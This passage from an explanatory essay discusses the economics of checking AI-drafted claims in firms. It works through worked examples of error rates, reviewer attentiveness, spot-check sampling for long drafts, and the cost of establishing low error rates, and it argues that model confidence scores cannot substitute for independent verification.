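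*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar trend for whole firms. It argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which pushes firms to use output nobody has checked.

Suppose a firm produces 1,000 AI-drafted claims a week, and 1.5% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of those 15 errors, one or two reach clients. A better model lowers the error rate to 0.5%, so the firm doubles its output to 2,000 claims, of which 10 are wrong. If the reviewers have become less attentive and catch only half, five errors reach clients. The numbers are invented, but they show how about three times as many errors could reach clients even after the model's error rate falls by two-thirds.

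Longer drafts cause a similar problem. Suppose half of all documents contain two wrong claims and the rest contain none. According to *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a reader who wants to be 80% sure that a document that passed a spot check is free of errors has to check 5 claims if the document has 10, and 40 if it has 80. Notes eight times as long therefore need eight times as much checking for the same assurance, and a firm can easily reduce that work by limiting the length of drafts.

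A firm also has to establish that the error rate has fallen. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, reviewers have to check about 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. For 0.1%, they have to check about 3,000, which would cost $12,000 at $4 each. A model's confidence scores can't replace these checks. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy without using independently known answers. This rules out relying on a language model's judgment of the output for that guarantee.

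Error rates also fall at different speeds for different tasks. In Ahuja's tests, all the models extracted fixed fields such as fund terms without a mistake, but they were right only about 80% of the time when reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions. A firm could stop checking most extracted fields by hand but still check every reconciliation.
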